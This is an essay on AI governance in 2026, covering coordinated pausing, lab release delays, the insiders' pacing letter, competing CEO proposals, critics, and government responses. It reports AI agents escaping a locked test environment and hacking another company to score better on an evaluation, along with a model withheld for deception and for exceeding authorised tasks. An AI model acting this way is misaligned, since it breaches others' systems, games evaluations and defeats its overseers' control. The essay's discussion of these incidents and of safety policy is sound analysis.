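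In *Coordinated Pausing*, Alaga and Schuett had proposed that developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses some of its work and notifies the others, who pause related work as well. They all resume once they have adequate precautions in place. A dangerous discovery by one company would therefore make its rivals more careful, whereas the companies' own policies allow them to respond by becoming less careful. The scheme needs every important developer to take part, and it has no way to restrain one that refuses.

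Companies don't always give way to competition. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, it was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Anthropic also delayed the start of training on its next model by six weeks and pushed back its release schedule.

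These decisions are good evidence that safety tests can stop a release. They are weaker evidence that a company would accept a serious loss, because OpenAI had a better-behaved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on sale by November, and a model that is deceptive and exceeds its instructions is also a poor product. It would be harder for a company to withhold a model that customers loved and only the safety staff distrusted.

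### From a pause to "pacing"

In the summer of 2026, the companies began to talk openly about slowing down, because AI was starting to do a large part of the work of improving AI, as I. J. Good had predicted in 1965. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic's new research institute would study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that Anthropic had promised to publish how much its own work was speeding up.

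On 4 June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, which warned, according to Fortune (2026), that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. The company said it would support a pause if "multiple well-resourced labs" near the frontier, in several countries, agreed to stop on the same terms, but it was not confident that anyone could verify such an agreement. Verdict quotes its warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

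Sceptics noted that Anthropic had filed for a stock market flotation only days earlier. Scientific American reported their suspicion that the company was drawing regulators' attention to the most advanced AI while still racing towards it. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, complained that the big companies were all jumping on a "hype train". The condition also required nothing of Anthropic in June, because no other company had offered to stop.

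The attack on Hugging Face was harder to dismiss as marketing. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and had also hacked into at least one other company, Modal Labs, to score better on an evaluation. Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its model training because of it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company may prefer that everyone slow down, but it does better for itself by carrying on, whatever the others do.

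A week later, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported that the signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta and included chief executives and chief scientists. Within days, over 1,200 people had signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development.

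In an open letter, employees of frontier AI labs called for international coordination to make it possible to pace automated research. They did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Their reason, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, was that no single company or country can slow things down alone. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorsed the request and would have gone further, but thought the most important thing about the letter was how frightened its signatories were of what might come next.

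The request was modest, but it addressed the main weakness of the Asilomar Principles. Their signatories had no way to check on one another, and an agreement to slow down requires one first.

### Amodei's proposals

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI more capable, so that safety work can keep up. He thought rogue agents might be able to take over the whole internet in as little as six months. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes how other CEOs responded over the next nine hours. In June a doubter had told Scientific American that Musk would never slow down, but Musk announced within about an hour of the essay that "Dario is right". Altman agreed at lunchtime, and Hassabis said in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

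Amodei still thought the 2023 pause letter had been premature. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports his argument that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents, so studying them for signs of dangerous motives was like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Amodei had changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors and because of the attack on Hugging Face.

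The comparison with bacteria is a fair reason to think that six months of research in 2023 would have taught people little about dangerous agents, but a much weaker one for having delayed preparations. Setting up inspections and negotiating with China both take a long time, and both can start before a dangerous model exists.

He proposed three steps in September. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Democratic governments and the industry would then control the pace of AI together. Finally, the United States would seek an agreement with China on safety, while still restricting exports of advanced technology to it. Anthropic took the first step by itself, and the evaluators' access is to be permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*).

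Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, independent audits and resident evaluators, and would let the government block training or releases. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would interrupt the cycle that Good described.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, opposes a general halt, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In June the company had said it would support a pause if its rivals joined in, which treats a pause as desirable but difficult. By November Amodei thought a pause would be a mistake even if it were possible.

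How much slowing he has in mind also depends on China. He wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies are ahead, or Chinese projects will overtake them. If American companies had a six-month lead, for example, two 90-day waits could use it up. Yudkowsky had set the same limit in 2001 on the pauses in his controlled ascent.

Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy with an unusually concrete account of how one company can influence others. When recruits say they joined because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. His account is plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can easily copy. It is less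 convincing as an explanation of how one company could persuade another to give up months of progress, for which Amodei himself now wants a law.

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman still want to build smarter AI, and they value competition because it gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power.

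Altman and Brockman's reason for the limits departs further from the early mission than anything Amodei has written. They warn that people may be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it is vastly beyond human understanding. They want people to remain in charge even if the AI's goals are good, whereas Yudkowsky would have regarded the need to control a Friendly AI as a sign of failure.

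Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He has a point, because the limits would "evolve", and a developer could pass each one by convincing someone that its safeguards were good enough. The limits might be strict if an independent regulator with the power to refuse made that judgement, but they would hardly restrain a developer that judged its own safeguards.

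### Who gains from a slowdown?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company gets the government to write rules in its favour. He argued that a large company can spread the cost of audits and evaluators over one family of models, while businesses with many small custom models cannot. In September he had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily, and said that if they refused, everyone would know that their appeals were a bid for regulatory capture or an "election-season psyop".

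The point about costs is sound, and it is a good reason to apply expensive rules only to the most advanced models. Amodei describes his plan as legislation for frontier AI, so a well-drafted version could leave most small businesses alone. But VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, because people can download and alter them. Sacks's objection will become stronger as lawmakers take that worry more seriously.

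His dare is less persuasive. A company may refuse to slow down alone out of greed, or because it expects its rivals to carry on without it, so a refusal is poor evidence of a plot. In any case, Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some of their models since then.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products do. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's strict liability rules take effect on 9 December. Liability gives companies a good reason to prevent harm that they can afford to pay for, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe, because nobody could sue after human extinction and no company can pay out more than it owns.

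Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing the manifestos of technology executives, questions Amodei's right to decide much more than his motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Bill Hibbard asked the Singularity Institute much the same question in 2003.

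In October the critics got better evidence when Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's control. Companies could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

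Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives, and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it was under existing law. He thought Anthropic's business interests had won. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that Anthropic had said it would rewrite part of the bill. The company had defended the draft as a set of sensible policies it had openly recommended since June.

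The word "imminent" is probably a bigger problem than the number of victims. The movement's central worry has always been an AI that seems safe until it is too powerful to stop, and an official who had to prove imminent danger might never be able to act in time. Amodei's November plan would let the government block training, but whether that makes it stronger will depend on what the government has to prove first.

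According to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026), chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that the executives' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. Antitrust law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less, and a promise to improve products more slowly can look like such an agreement. Alaga and Schuett had warned of this difficulty with coordinated pausing.

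Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for talks about safety, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit may fail, since several executives publicly agreeing with an essay is quite different from a secret deal. But fear of such suits could discourage the private discussions that a real agreement would need. The risk of being sued is another reason to prefer a law, because companies that are legally required to slow down do not need a pact with each other.

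### Leave the companies or stay?

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's September essay. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). His resignation set off a wave of public and political concern. David Sacks suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" it (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

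On 8 October Bengio gave the same advice to everyone in Coxon's position, in an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio is one of the most respected researchers in the field and had signed both of the 2023 statements and the one in 2025, so safety staff could not easily ignore the advice.

The argument for leaving is that a company needs skilled people more than almost anything else. People who work on safety may help it build better products and reassure customers, even if they don't intend to. Methods that researchers developed to make AI safer have already helped make chatbots profitable. A resignation, such as Coxon's, also attracts attention that an internal memo does not.

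Other people stay because, unlike outsiders, they can study models before release and argue against releasing them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, but judges current models to be low-risk. Amodei says he asked himself as early as 2016 whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the danger depended on the choices of the people building AI, rather than on fixed odds like those of a die roll.

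Some evidence suggests that insiders have influence. According to VandeHei and Allen, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had come to believe by November that their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Amodei confirmed part of this in the same essay in which he described Anthropic's delays. Nobody outside the company can tell how far the employees caused the delays.

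Amodei's story about recruits suggests one reason both courses may be needed. Companies compete for people who care about safety because those people might go elsewhere. If safety researchers will stay whatever happens, their employers have much less reason to listen to them. But if they all leave at once, the company will decide whether to release a model without anyone who shares their concerns. The case for staying is therefore strongest for researchers who have decided in advance what would make them leave.

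### What governments will accept

The Trump administration has resisted binding rules but has still sought some oversight of AI companies. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told officials to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to EM360Tech, developers can also choose to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order did not require developers to get a licence.

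Later that month the Commerce Department took a much harder line, ordering Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It cited national security concerns that the Council on Foreign Relations describes as undefined. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended both models entirely for several weeks to comply. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it.

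In 2001 Yudkowsky doubted that governments could do much about AI except get in the way. These episodes show that the American government can hold back the most advanced models within days. However, it acted to keep powerful technology from foreigners, and such a rule does nothing to stop an American company from losing control of its own AI in an American data centre.

The administration has rejected a slowdown because of competition with China. "We can't pause," the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 8 September, arguing that the Chinese would not, and that if they pulled ahead on AI "then nothing else matters" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Sacks told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that safety was the developers' job. Politicians have also tired of hearing AI developers warn about the danger they are creating. *Washington's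 message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that lawmakers and White House officials increasingly saw the AI companies' leaders as a political liability. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic for Amodei's November proposals.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further than Amodei. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objected, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, that the bill would make existing systems illegal. Casar has since prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. The original bill is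 the closest thing in Congress to what MIRI wants, but MIRI thinks a worldwide halt is necessary, and one country's law could not achieve that by itself.

Other governments have mostly looked for an agreement that everyone can sign. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to support outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Three weeks later Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI.

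Few of these people object to research on making AI safe, the part of the early mission that costs competitors least. They disagree about the rest:

| | Is there a serious danger? | What should governments do? | Should development halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Require audits and resident evaluators, with power to block training | No, but it should slow down |
| OpenAI | Yes | Support shared limits on superintelligence | Only at a threshold, until safeguards are ready |
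| Google DeepMind's Hassabis | Yes | Agree a global pact on human control | No, but he supports slower development |
| Trump administration | Mainly from falling behind China | Leave safety to developers, but restrict foreign access to some models | No |
| Paris Call signatories | Yes | Share warnings and encourage outside testing | They made no such demand |
| Sanders and Casar | Yes | Ban superintelligence | Yes |

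Bessent's argument depends on what China would do, and the evidence on that has become less clear. In September Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having the same kind of second thoughts as the American companies. In November the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), which warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

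The essay makes it harder to assume that Chinese leaders would refuse any agreement, though an essay does not set policy, and a government that fears an intelligence explosion could still want to be the first to cause one. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauds. A hotline is far less than a treaty, but two governments that could not tell each other about an accident would be unlikely to agree to slow down.
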